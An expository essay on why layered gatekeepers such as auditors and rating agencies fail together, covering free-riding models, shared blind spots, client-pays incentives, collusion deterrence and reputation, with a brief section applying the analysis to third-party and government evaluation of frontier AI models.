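# How layered checks fail when auditors, rating agencies and AI reviewers rely on one another

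## Gatekeepers and layered checks

A gatekeeper, in corporate law and finance, is an outside party whose approval a company needs or wants, and who can block misconduct by withholding that approval. Auditors, credit rating agencies and securities analysts are the usual examples, and many writers add lawyers and investment banks. Large companies and large deals usually face several gatekeepers. When several checkers examine the same company or product, at the same time or in sequence, the arrangement is a layered review. Its appeal is that if one checker misses a fraud, the next should catch it. Several layers of review failed together at Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, and again with the American mortgage securities that collapsed in value before and during the 2008 financial crisis.

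### What the checkers do and who pays them

A company's managers write its accounts, and they know far more about its finances than the people who lend to it or buy its shares. An auditor can check things that investors cannot, for example by counting the stock in the warehouse. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, describes the job in *All About Auditors* (2002). An independent accountant studies the company's internal controls, inspects its books, observes, asks questions and seeks confirmations until there is enough evidence for an opinion on whether the accounts are fair and follow the accounting rules. If the evidence does not support a favorable opinion, the auditor must get the company to change the accounts or decline to issue the standard report. The opinion concerns "material" misstatements, meaning ones large enough to matter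 to an investor. It covers fraud as well as honest error, according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2025) from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms.

The company pays for the audit, and a committee of its own board appoints the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work, as the *In-Depth Guide to Public Company Auditing* explains. American law nonetheless gives the auditor a duty to the public. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), a dispute over whether the tax authorities could see an auditor's working papers, the U.S. Supreme Court described a public responsibility "transcending any employment relationship with the client". *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes the Court's words but counters that corporations are the auditors' clients and that auditors have every reason to keep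 them happy.

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to pay its debts. It assigns a letter grade, typically from AAA at the top to D for default, and debt rated below BBB- is considered riskier than "investment grade". The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* stresses that a rating is a prediction, not a guarantee, and doesn't cover other risks, such as a fall in the market price. Bond buyers use ratings because few of them could analyse thousands of borrowers themselves. Borrowers or securities issuers pay the largest agencies for their ratings, which gives an agency a motive to grade generously and keep the business. Some smaller agencies charge investors instead, but investors who already hold a bond also have an interest in its grade. The SEC can inspect registered agencies, but the law bars it from regulating their methods or the substance of their ratings.

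Securities analysts study companies, publish earnings forecasts and advise investors to buy, hold or sell the shares. Many work for banks and brokers. The companies they study do not pay them, but may well pay their employers, for instance to arrange a share issue. A company can sell stock without an analyst's signature, so analysts have less power to block a company than auditors do. Still, companies want favourable coverage, and John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, counts analysts as gatekeepers alongside auditors, attorneys and rating agencies in *Gatekeepers* (2006).

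"Client pays" describes any arrangement in which the party being checked chooses and pays the checker. For credit ratings, the usual term is "issuer pays".

### Reputation as the gatekeeper's stake

The classic explanation of why anyone would trust a checker whom the client pays begins with the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from but might have prevented. An accountant, for example, can stop a fraudulent share sale by refusing to sign, provided the company cannot go ahead without the signature. The accountant does not have to investigate like a detective or report anyone to the police.

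Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, calls such professionals "reputational intermediaries" who pledge their good name to vouch for information that investors cannot easily verify. The pledge is credible because the gatekeeper is a repeat player. For example, an audit firm with a thousand clients of equal size earns a thousandth of its income from each, while a scandal at any one of them could drive away many of the rest, so helping a client to cheat would risk far more income than it protects.

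*AI Gatekeepers*, by the law professor Katja Langenbucher (2026), gathers the conditions under which this bargain breaks down. Investors often cannot tell afterwards that a gatekeeper failed, so it suffers little for the failure. One client's fees, especially for consulting work sold alongside the audit, can grow large enough to outweigh the firm's wider reputation. That reputation is also a remote concern for individuals inside the firm, who may do better by accommodating management. A client that brings in a tiny share of a thousand-client firm's business may account for most of a partner's career. In Coffee's account of the 1990s, which fits this picture, the expected legal cost of going along with a client's misbehaviour fell while the expected benefit rose, and companies managed their earnings more and had to correct more published accounts.

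The arguments so far concern one gatekeeper at a time. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Andrew Tuch, another law professor, objected that earlier theory had assumed either a single gatekeeper or several who could each deter fraud alone, whereas the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a real deal depend on one another. That dependence determines how much a second or third checker adds.

### What a second and third checker add

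Suppose three checkers examine the same accounts, and each misses 10% of frauds. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, a fraud has a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of getting past all three. Engineers reason about backup systems in the same way. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints a passage by the political scientist Jonathan Bendor about a car whose brake circuits each fail one time in ten. Adding a second independent circuit cuts the chance of having no brakes to 1 in 100, and a third cuts it to 1 in 1,000.

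If the second and third checkers accept the first one's work without checking it, they miss every fraud that the first one misses. The three together then let 1 in 10 frauds through, as many as one checker would, so three signatures give investors no more protection than one.

The general rule covers both cases. The chance that a fraud passes all three is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed).

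Independence sets every term at 0.1. Complete acceptance sets the last two at 1. Most real arrangements lie somewhere between, and a checker's overall record does not reveal where, because what matters is how B performs on the particular cases that A got wrong. (The 10% is an illustration. Nobody knows the true share of frauds that auditors miss, since frauds that nobody found appear in no count.)

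Reliance means taking another party's statement as true without testing it. Some reliance is unavoidable and sensible, since a rating agency could not practically re-audit every borrower. But the law limits it. In *Arthur Young*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an auditor cannot simply accept a company's assurance that its tax reserves are adequate, and must check independently as far as possible. If management prevents this, the auditor must qualify the opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give any, which warns investors that something may be wrong. Reliance is dangerous when it is undisclosed, because readers then mistake an untested statement for a tested one.

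The multiplication also requires all three checkers to examine the same thing. If only the auditor examines the books, while the lawyer reads the contracts and the analyst studies the market, only one checker is in a position to catch an accounting fraud, however many checkers the deal has. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2016) describes this as fragmentation of the gatekeeping net.

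### Three ways the layers fail together

*Effort falls because others are checking.* Checkers free-ride when they do less because another's work will protect them too. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a well-known article by Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, examines whether extra guards make nuclear sites safer. In the passages that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan notes that a mechanical backup has no awareness of the part it backs up, whereas people and agencies know about each other and may do less because they believe someone else will do the work. He calls this "social shirking".

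Free-riding can make several checkers less reliable than one. If three independent checkers each relax until they miss half of all frauds, 1 in 8 frauds gets past all three, whereas one careful checker might miss only 1 in 10. (The three do worse than that one checker if each misses more than about 46%.) A short theoretical paper, *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives the same possibility from a model in which team members choose their own effort. However, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn observed that such arguments show that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. To find out how much people relax, researchers have to compare hours worked, items tested and errors caught with and without a second checker. The natural remedy is to make somebody answer for the result, so that nobody can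 assume the job belongs to someone else.

*All the layers share one blind spot.* Everyone may work hard and honestly and still make the same error because they use the same data, method or assumption. Nuclear engineers call the hardware version common-cause failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* defines it as the failure of several redundant components from a shared cause within the period that the risk analysis covers. It reports that such failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems in American commercial reactors. The space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986, is another example. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, one to back up the other. Managers at the rocket's manufacturer first supported a delay because of the cold, then changed their minds when an official reminded them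 of the second seal. Historians agree that the cold had made both seals less resilient, but disagree about why the managers gave way.

Even a small blind spot shared by all the checkers makes layered checks much less effective. If three checkers use a method that cannot reveal 1% of frauds, and each misses 10% overall, together they miss about 1 in 93, rather than the 1 in 1,000 they would miss if their errors were independent. A fourth checker with the same method improves that only to about 1 in 99, whereas a fourth who also misses 10%, but independently of the other three, would improve it to about 1 in 930. More effort with the same method does not help either, and heavier penalties help only if they push someone to use different data or a different method. The SEC's bulletin suggests comparing ratings from several agencies because their views may differ, which is good advice to the extent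 that they do.

Assessing layered checks requires evidence about whether their errors coincide, and it is easy to look for it in the wrong place. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission complains that plant operators have spent considerable resources trying to prove that a failure was isolated, either by testing the backup equipment successfully or by showing that it contained different small parts. The underlying cause was an organisational fault, such as poor maintenance, that could affect all the equipment. Similarly, two audit firms with different staff and software may both rely on the same documents prepared by the client.

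When checkers are paid to approve, even a diligent and independent one can find a fraud and sign off anyway to keep the client. Suppose each of three independent checkers catches 90% of frauds but approves half of those it catches. Each then passes 55% of frauds, and about 1 in 6 gets past all three. Fraud can also get through when every checker is honest, if the client can choose among them. If a company needs only one approval and can ask three honest, independent checkers in turn, each with the same 90% catch rate, its fraud has a 27% chance of being approved. Extra checkers therefore protect investors when each has a veto, but help the client when it can choose whose approval to use.

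To test for this failure, researchers have to compare the verdicts that the same kind of checker gives on the same kind of product when different parties choose or pay the checker. The remedies are to change who chooses and pays the checker, or to penalize false approvals more heavily. Neither remedy will make two checkers disagree if they rely on the same faulty model.

The three failures look alike from outside because in each case several respected gatekeepers approved something that turned out to be unsound. The mortgage ratings show how hard it can be to tell which failure occurred. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports two rival explanations for those ratings. One is that the agencies shared a widespread belief that house prices would hold up, and the other is that issuers were paying them. Both could be true. A wrong diagnosis still does harm because the remedies can conflict.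 Making one party answer for the whole conclusion should make that party more careful, but it gives the others another reason to relax.

### The same structure in AI

Frontier AI, the most capable AI models at any given time, is now also checked in layers. The company that builds a model tests it and may publish a risk report, a written argument about how much danger its models pose and why. Outside organisations, known as third-party evaluators, test some models or review the company's safety claims. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test some models. Langenbucher has applied gatekeeper theory to a related market, the audit firms, start-ups and accredited bodies that check whether AI systems comply with the law. Langenbucher concludes that one proposal from finance, holding gatekeepers liable even when they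 were not careless, would not work well there. For frontier models, the first question is whether company review, outside evaluation and government testing share the conditions under which auditors and rating agencies failed together. If they do, the next question is which rules for dividing responsibility among the reviewers could prevent a repeat.

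## Models of free-riding among several checkers

Economists and game theorists have modelled how much effort self-interested checkers would make if they knew that others were checking too. The models make different assumptions about what a check costs, who gains when somebody finds the fraud, and what each checker can see. Depending on these assumptions, adding a checker can make a fraud more likely to get through or can keep the first checker honest.

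### The volunteer's dilemma

The simplest model is the volunteer's dilemma. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, used it to explain diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency to one another. In an auditing version, N checkers examine the same fraudulent company. Each can pay a cost c to check it properly. If at least one does, the fraud comes to light and all gain b, say by staying out of court. If none does, they gain nothing. The benefit b is larger than c, and each checker chooses without knowing what the others will do.

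A lone checker has an easy choice, since b − c is better than nothing. In a group, each would rather have somebody else pay. Diekmann looked at the equilibrium in which every checker skips the check with the same probability q and none can do better by behaving differently. That requires checking and skipping to be equally attractive. Checking brings b − c for certain. Skipping brings b unless the other N − 1 checkers all skip as well, so on average it is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)). Setting the two equal gives

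q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)),

and the chance that all N skip is

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

When a check costs a quarter of what it gains (c/b = 0.25), the results are:

| Checkers | Chance that each one skips | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 71% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% |

If five checkers each skipped only a quarter of the time, as they do in pairs, all five would skip together in about one case in 1,000. They all skip together far more often than that because each one counts on the other four. As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks rises towards c/b, which is 25% here. Each checker ends up with b − c on average, the same as if it checked every time, so none gains from having the others.

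Raising the stakes makes it less likely that every checker skips. If a check costs only a tenth of what it gains, all five checkers in a group skip about 6% of the time. An evolutionary model, *Cooperation as a volunteers dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, also supports making failure more damaging. Having only one volunteer do the job helps less than one might expect. Bergstrom (2012) modeled this in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, where everyone could volunteer anonymously, and the chance that nobody came forward still rose with the size of the group.

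The game also has N other equilibria, in each of which one checker always checks and the others never do. No fraud gets through in these, but the checkers have to settle who does the work, and Diekmann found a definitive answer to what a rational player should do only for the case where players can talk beforehand. On this model, one checker who knows the job is theirs stops more fraud than any number of checkers who are all equally free to leave it to someone else.

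People free-ride less than the formula predicts. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993), 328 students in Mannheim faced this choice for money, with a check that cost half of what it gained. With one partner, 39% skipped the check, against a predicted 50%. With four partners, 72% skipped it, against a predicted 84%. At these rates, nobody would have checked in about 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five, while the formula predicted 25% and 42%. With some thirty students in each condition, the difference between 15% and 19% could easily be chance. Later experiments gave similar results. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg 2025) reviews this literature and reports that members of larger groups contribute less, but that experimenters have typically not found larger groups failing more often.

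Diekmann also gave some players a lower cost of checking than their partners. In the mixed equilibrium, the player with the lower cost skips more often, because each player must skip at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between checking and skipping. The students did the opposite. When checking cost one player 10 points and the partner 50, 5% of the players with the lower cost skipped, compared with 81% of those with the higher cost. Having an obvious candidate to do the check seems to solve much of the problem in a pair, but this is less clear in a larger group. With a smaller advantage (40 points against 50), a third of the players with the lower cost skipped when they had one partner, and 70% when they had four. For analysts and rating agencies, the auditor is an obvious candidate because it has access to the company's books. They will probably leave the books to the auditor, which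 does little harm as long as the auditor actually checks them.

### When a check can fail

The volunteer's dilemma understates the value of layered review because it assumes that one check always finds the fraud, so a second adds nothing. Ginzburg's model drops that assumption. It concerns voters who investigate a political claim and share what they learn, but the same math applies to checkers who all benefit when any one of them finds a fraud.

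Each checker decides how many hours to search. The next hour is useful only if everyone's search would otherwise fail and that hour succeeds, so a checker stops when

v × M × h = c.

Here v is the value to the checker of finding the fraud, M is the chance that everyone misses it, h is the chance that the next hour of checking finds it if the earlier hours have not, and c is the cost of an hour. Then M = c/(v × h). The number of checkers affects M only through h, because checkers who expect help stop sooner, and h may be higher or lower at that point.

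Suppose an hour of searching costs 1, finding the fraud is worth 100, and every hour has the same 10% chance of success. Then M is 10%. A lone checker searches for about 22 hours. Two checkers search for about 11 hours each, so investors get two signatures but no more total work, and the fraud still gets past both checkers about 10% of the time.

Extra checkers help if the evidence tends to turn up early, because each checker then stops while the search is still productive. If it tends to turn up late, because a checker has to learn the business before anything looks odd, they all stop too soon and M rises. Ginzburg concludes that better-connected voters know more about simple facts, such as how a politician voted, and less about difficult ones, such as whether the politician is corrupt. By the same reasoning, extra checkers would catch more arithmetic errors but fewer well-hidden frauds,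 which are the main reason for wanting several checkers.

### Why a shared outcome weakens effort

The same problem arises when checkers share the consequences of good or bad work. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies teams in which each member chooses how hard to work and nobody can observe more than the team's joint output. Suppose three partners in an audit firm split profits and losses equally, and an extra hour of checking costs one partner $200 worth of effort but saves the firm $300. The hour is worth working, but the partner who works it bears the whole cost and receives only $100 of the benefit, so no partner works it.

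Changing how the partners split the firm's earnings won't get them all to work the right amount. Each partner would do so only if they gained a full dollar from each extra dollar the firm makes. The partners' gains from that dollar have to add up to one dollar, so at most one partner can gain all of it.

More elaborate rules for dividing the money, including ones with sudden jumps in pay, also fail. Border (2004) sets out the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. When output falls a little, nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. At the efficient level of effort, the amount a member could save by slacking roughly equals the output the team would lose. Deterring all n members therefore takes total cuts of about n times the lost output, but a rule that pays out exactly what the team earns can cut total pay only by the lost output itself.

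Holmstrom's solution is to drop the requirement that the members' payments add up to the value of the team's output. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed payment if the team reaches the efficient output and nothing if it falls short, and the members don't keep the remainder. Any member who slacks therefore loses the whole payment. The equivalent for gatekeepers would be to penalize each one for the entire loss. If three gatekeepers would share equal liability for missing a fraud that costs investors $300 million, each weighs its effort against a $100 million penalty. Making each one liable for the full loss raises that penalty to $300 million.

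Under this scheme, a member who expects the others to fall short has little reason to try, and an outsider who keeps the leftover money profits when the team fails. The scheme also assumes that members don't mind risk. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that it does not work in general when they do. Over a wide range of cases, the best contract that still pays out everything the team earns is then a "massacre", which punishes every member but one for a poor result and which a securities regulator seems unlikely to adopt.

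### Joint audits by unequal firms

In a joint audit, two firms share the work and sign one report, for which both are responsible. France has required joint audits of public companies since 1966. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, built the first theoretical model of joint audits and found that they can leave investors with weaker evidence than an audit by a single firm, contrary to the usual argument that two firms do better than one.

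Deng and colleagues compared three regimes: a single audit by one big firm, a joint audit by two big firms, and a joint audit by one big firm and one small one. They assumed that a big firm can make its evidence more precise at a lower extra cost than a small firm can, and that it bears a larger share of the losses from a misstatement, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. In their model, two big firms together produce evidence exactly as precise as one big firm does alone, for a lower fee. A big firm and a small one together produce less precise evidence than the big firm would alone.

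An example with invented numbers reproduces this pattern. Each unit of evidence lowers the expected cost of misstatements by $12. A big firm's first unit costs it $1, its second $2, its third $3 and so on, while a small firm pays twice as much for each. Each firm counts only its own savings and gathers evidence until the next unit would cost it more than it saves.

| Who audits | Share of misstatement cost | Units of evidence | Total |
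|---|---|---|---|
| One big firm | All of it | 12 | 12 |
| Two big firms | Half each | 6 + 6 | 12 |
| One big, one small | Two thirds big, one third small | 8 + 2 | 10 |
| One big, one small | Half each | 6 + 3 | 9 |

When two big firms each save $6 per unit of checking, each stops at six units. Both are free-riding, but the total is still 12, and the work costs less because each firm does only the cheap early units. If a big firm is paired with a small one and bears all of the misstatement cost, the big firm does all 12 units and the small firm does none, so both sign an audit that only one performed. If the small firm takes over a third of that cost, the big firm drops four units and the small firm adds only two, because part of the incentive to check has moved to the firm that finds checking more expensive. The evidence gets weaker as the small firm's share of the cost rises.

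According to *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, a big and a small firm auditing together charge less than a single auditor if they are nearly equal in skill and the big firm bears most of the misstatement cost. That makes sense because fees have to cover expected lawsuits as well as the work, and weak evidence leads to more lawsuits. The comparison leaves out the fixed cost of coordinating two firms, which could exceed the savings.

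Regulators were interested in the mixed pair. The European Commission had been considering a rule that large companies hire at least one auditor from outside the four largest firms, partly to help smaller firms enter the market. Deng and colleagues warn that such a rule could damage audit quality.

The result depends on the two firms splitting one fixed cost. In the toy example, if each firm instead faced the entire $12, as in Holmstrom's remedy, the big firm would gather 12 units of evidence and the small one 6, for a total of 18. The example also adds the two firms' evidence together as if their errors were independent, which overstates the benefit of every kind of joint audit.

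### When gatekeepers see different pieces

Free-riding is a problem among checkers who can do one another's work. On many deals, each checker sees a different part of the company, so none can replace another. Tuch's theory of liability for interdependent gatekeepers starts from this observation.

Suppose a company books a large sale in December, and a separate letter lets the buyer return the goods in January. The accountant has the invoice and the lawyer has the letter. Neither document looks fraudulent alone. If each reads carefully 90% of the time and they compare notes, they catch the scheme 81% of the time. If they don't compare notes, they never catch it, however carefully they read.

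In the volunteer's dilemma, a checker has a reason to relax when a colleague is diligent. But if the fraud shows only when the checkers' findings are combined, a diligent colleague makes a checker's own work more useful, and a lazy one makes it pointless. Either diligence or neglect can then spread through a group of gatekeepers.

Tuch compares gatekeepers in this position to joint tortfeasors, people whose wrongful acts together cause one injury. A gatekeeper liable only for its own part of a deal can truthfully say that part was sound, but possible liability for the whole deal gives it a reason to ask what the others have seen. Tuch identifies gaps that fragmentation leaves in American securities law, suggests reforms to compel gatekeepers to cooperate, and applies the theory to proposals made after the 2008 crisis to hold credit rating agencies liable as gatekeepers.

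Joint liability doesn't by itself solve Holmstrom's free-rider problem. If investors recover their loss once and the gatekeepers split the damages in fixed shares, each gatekeeper again weighs only a fraction of the harm. If only careless gatekeepers have to pay, one that slacks while the others are careful is liable for the full loss, so the legal definition of carelessness matters as much as the principle of joint liability. Cooperation among gatekeepers also carries a risk, because a lawyer who learns about the company's finances from the accountant will repeat the accountant's mistakes.

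### Paying one checker to catch another

The models so far assume that checkers are honest, if sometimes lazy. When a client can buy a checker's silence, a second checker may be valuable simply as a threat to the first. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models shareholders who can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, or external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may call for random external audits. Harsher punishment for the manager has a drawback in this model, because a manager with more to lose will offer a larger bribe.

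That solution needs somebody incorruptible. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, asked what to do if every available supervisor would take a large enough bribe. They proposed sending two supervisors. If their reports disagree, the truthful supervisor, who has the evidence, collects a reward and the liar pays a penalty. Suppose the client gains $100 by cheating, and can therefore offer each supervisor at most $50, and the reward and the penalty are $60 each. If one supervisor tells the truth, the other gets nothing for honesty and loses a net $10 by lying. If one lies, the other gets $60 for honesty and $50 for lying. Honesty pays better in both cases, although both supervisors would earn more if they both lied than if they both told the truth.

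Since two supervisors cost twice as much as one, Kofman and Lawarrée then looked at sending the second only some of the time. Higher penalties are not enough to make this work. If supervisors never know whether they are first or second, each may take the bribe because the other is likely to take it too, in which case neither expects to pay the penalty. Always telling the second supervisor that they are second doesn't work either, because the client can offer a bribe larger than the reward.

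Sometimes informing the second supervisor, without letting the client know, does work if the penalty is large enough. A supervisor who knows that the first one lied can collect a guaranteed reward for reporting it, and the client, who has already paid one bribe, can't afford to match that reward.

Kofman and Lawarrée's model requires that the supervisors be unable to talk to each other. Kofman and Lawarrée concede that collusion becomes more likely when the same people meet repeatedly, as people at large audit firms and rating agencies do. The model also assumes that supervisors learn the truth without effort, so it covers bribery but not laziness.

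Dividing the work can also make checkers harder to bribe. Kofman and Lawarrée describe a model by Laffont and Martimort in which duplicating the auditors reduces what each one knows and can decide, so the client gains less by bribing any one of them. The fragmentation that worries Tuch helps prevent bribery here, so a regulator who fears both concealment and bribery has to decide which is the bigger danger.

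*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) is about laziness in monitors. The working version (Rahman 2010) begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who employs Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. Ann can't see whether Bob does it. If she pays him for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without looking, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to look. Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till now and then, and to pay Bob only if his report matches what she did.

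Suppose the count takes Bob $5 worth of effort and Ann takes money on one night in ten. She has to pay him at least $50 for reporting a mismatch on those nights, and about $5.60 for reporting none on the others. Guessing then leaves him no better off than counting. The less often she takes money, the more she has to pay him for reporting a mismatch, and Rahman notes that in reality there may be a limit to what she can pay.

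Such tests are common. American airport security projects images of bombs onto inspectors' screens, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers on patrol. These tests don't work if somebody warns the person being tested, and a checker may learn to spot planted errors but miss kinds of fraud that nobody has thought to plant.

A test that shows whether a particular checker did the work also allows each checker to have a separate stake. In the volunteer's dilemma with b = $100 and c = $25, all five checkers skip 18% of the time. If each earns $20 for its own check, whatever the others do, the net cost of checking falls to $5 and all five skip only about 2% of the time. If the payment is more than $25, nobody skips.

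### What the models predict

The most basic prediction is that people check less when they know someone else will check the same thing. The number of frauds that get through is a poor test of this, because it can stay the same or even fall while every checker makes less effort. If Ginzburg's reasoning carries over, extra checkers should help most against simple errors and may do harm against well-hidden ones, so an experiment with only simple errors would make layered review look better than it is.

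Deng and colleagues' model of joint audits implies that a big firm and a small one would together produce weaker evidence than one big firm alone, and that the gap would widen as the small firm bears more of the misstatement cost. Two big firms would produce evidence as strong as one. *Joint Audits* (2018), a French study, did find lower audit quality where the two firms shared the work more evenly, although it had to infer the division of work from the division of fees.

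If Tuch is right, frauds will tend to survive at the boundary between one gatekeeper's documents and another's, and requiring gatekeepers to share what they know should expose more frauds. Rewarding a second checker for exposing the first should make the first more honest, though the effect should be weaker if the two expect to work together again.

The models also suggest a way to tell free-riding from a shared blind spot. Researchers could let some checkers each believe they are the only one checking. Those checkers should catch more frauds if the problem is free-riding, but keep missing the same ones if the problem is a shared blind spot.

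## Models of reputation when the client pays

Models of free-riding take a checker's stake in finding a fraud as given, whereas models of reputation derive it from the future business the checker would lose if people stopped trusting it. Reputation models then compare that loss with what one client can offer.

### The reputation condition

The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo set out the classic argument in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). An auditor spends time learning a new client's business, and a client that changes auditors has to pay for that learning again. The current auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than its work costs. It loses this margin if the client leaves, so the client can pressure it by threatening to go. But the auditor would also lose its margins on all its other clients if those clients found out that it had covered up a fraud. A larger firm has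 more to lose in this way, so DeAngelo expected larger firms to be more willing to report what they find.

The argument reached the courts in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*, in which investors in the bank Continental Illinois accused its auditor of going along with fraud. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. Judge Frank Easterbrook (1990), writing for the court, reasoned that an accountant's reputation is its most valuable asset, and that it would be irrational to risk it by joining in a client's fraud. Foley & Lardner's *Second Circuit and Seventh Circuit Affirm Dismissals* describes a later case in which the same court held that an auditor's interest in its fees was not enough to show intent to defraud, even assuming the auditor knew about the fraud.

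As a condition, honesty pays if

p × L > G,

where p is the chance that a false approval comes to light, L is the value of the future business that the checker would then lose, and G is what it gains by pleasing the client. Legal damages belong in L too, and Laby, in *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, mentions both kinds of harm.

Suppose an audit firm has 100 clients, each worth $10 million to it in future profits. One of them wants the firm to approve false accounts and will leave if it refuses. If exposure would drive away all 99 others, the firm would lose $990 million, and a chance of exposure of just over 1% would be enough to keep it honest. Suppose, less drastically, that the chance of exposure is 20% and that a fifth of the other clients would leave. The expected loss is then 0.2 × $198 million, or $39.6 million, which is still about four times the gain. Any one of the following changes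 reverses the answer:

| Change | Expected loss | Gain | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $39.6m | $10m | Yes |
| The chance of exposure is only 4% | $7.9m | $10m | No |
| The client also buys consulting, and is worth $50m | $39.6m | $50m | No |
| The firm has ten clients, worth $100m each | $36m | $100m | No |
| Only 5% of the other clients would leave | $9.9m | $10m | No |

In *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, the law professor Frank Partnoy (2004) concludes that reputation is an asset like any other, and that a profit-maximizing gatekeeper will use it up whenever that earns more than keeping it.

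### Late exposure, dependent partners and dominant clients

Investors often miss a gatekeeper's failure because share prices fall for many reasons, including chance. In an earlier article, *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Partnoy treats newly listed shares as a partial exception. Their buyers can soon compare the price they paid with the market price, so the sellers and their banks try very hard to prevent an early fall.

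Delay weakens the incentive to be honest even when exposure is likely eventually. With an 8% chance of exposure, the audit firm in the example expects to lose $15.8 million, so honesty is still more profitable. But if exposure takes five years and the firm discounts future losses at 10% a year, the expected loss is worth only $9.8 million today, which is too little to keep the firm honest. Partnoy points out that high interest rates therefore make false approvals more tempting, and that employees who depend on annual bonuses may discount the future far more heavily than their firm does. A gatekeeper that expects to leave the business soon has little future income to protect.

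The same condition applies to the partner who signs, but with different numbers. Suppose 200 partners share the firm's profits equally. Each partner bears about $200,000 of the $39.6 million expected loss, so one who would lose more than that in pay if the client left is better off signing. Fox (2008), in *Gatekeeper Failures*, notes that this problem grows with the firm, since each partner's share of the damage shrinks. Individual partners in larger firms therefore have less reason to be honest, even though DeAngelo argues that the firms themselves have more.

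At WorldCom, a telecommunications company whose accounts proved false in 2002, the auditors working on the account seem to have put the client first. According to Fox, they held a brainstorming session and correctly worked out that management would be most likely to exaggerate profits by recording everyday expenses as investments. They didn't test for it, because they hoped to win more consulting work.

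A firm can ask experienced colleagues with no ties to the client to review difficult decisions, or it can move partners between clients. It can also investigate and punish bad approvals afterwards, but Fox argues that a firm that finds its own partner at fault is admitting that it approved false accounts, which may help people who sue it. Fox suggests that firms could more safely investigate careless audits of accounts that turned out to be correct.

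When a few clients supply most of the business, the whole firm is in the partner's position. Each client is worth a lot, and the firm has fewer others to lose if its reputation suffers. New evaluators of AI models may start out this way. A firm that refuses one client may also lose others who hear about it and expect the same treatment. In *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (2019), Coffee suggests that many managers prefer a deferential, perfunctory audit. If so, a reputation for strictness could drive clients away, and L would be smaller than DeAngelo supposed, or even negative.

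A big company that is unhappy with its auditor's record may also find the alternatives no better, because there are only four large audit firms. Coffee suggests that these firms may treat their reputations as a "wasting asset", and need only avoid a scandal big enough to threaten their reputation for integrity. A few firms may have already used up their good names and survive by deferring to management. In *The Market for Liars*, McLennan and Park model two types of auditor with identical technology, only one of which starts with a reputation. Auditors who are equally able to find fraud may therefore have very different amounts to lose by hiding it.

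### Certificates that the law requires

In the ordinary account of reputation, a client pays an auditor because lenders trust it. O'Reilly's *The New, Post-Reputation Wall Street* describes hiring a respected accounting firm as renting its reputation to borrow more cheaply, for a fee no greater than the saving. Suppose a company borrows $500 million, and a trusted auditor's signature lowers its interest rate by 0.1 percentage points. The company saves $500,000 a year, so it will pay up to that amount for the signature. If lenders stop trusting the auditor, the signature no longer lowers the interest rate, and the company loses that reason to pay for it.

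Partnoy argues that this breaks down when the law requires the certificate. If a rule lets a pension fund buy only bonds with an investment-grade rating, a company that wants to sell bonds to the fund has to buy a rating, even if both consider it worthless. Partnoy calls the right to supply such certificates a "regulatory licence". The fee then depends on what access to the buyer is worth, so bad ratings need not reduce it much. This corresponds to the case in the audit example where only 5% of clients leave after exposure.

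American regulators began tying rules to credit ratings in 1973, and by 2001 hundreds of legal rules depended on them. The rules referred to "nationally recognized" agencies, which in practice meant Moody's, Standard & Poor's and one other. Legal scholars had often cited the long success of Moody's and Standard & Poor's as proof that reputation works. Partnoy replied that the rules, which effectively licensed the agencies, could explain much of that success. Ratings did correlate with defaults, but partly because agencies changed them after bad news was public.

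Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical appliances and other products, was another favourite example. Insurers founded it in 1901, and it first earned its standing without help from regulation. By 2001 more than a hundred provisions of federal regulations referred to it. Partnoy argues that its survival no longer proves that buyers trust its labels, but doesn't claim that the labels were inaccurate. Partnoy thinks auditors benefit less from regulation than rating agencies do, but more than a magazine such as *Consumer Reports*, which has to persuade its readers to pay.

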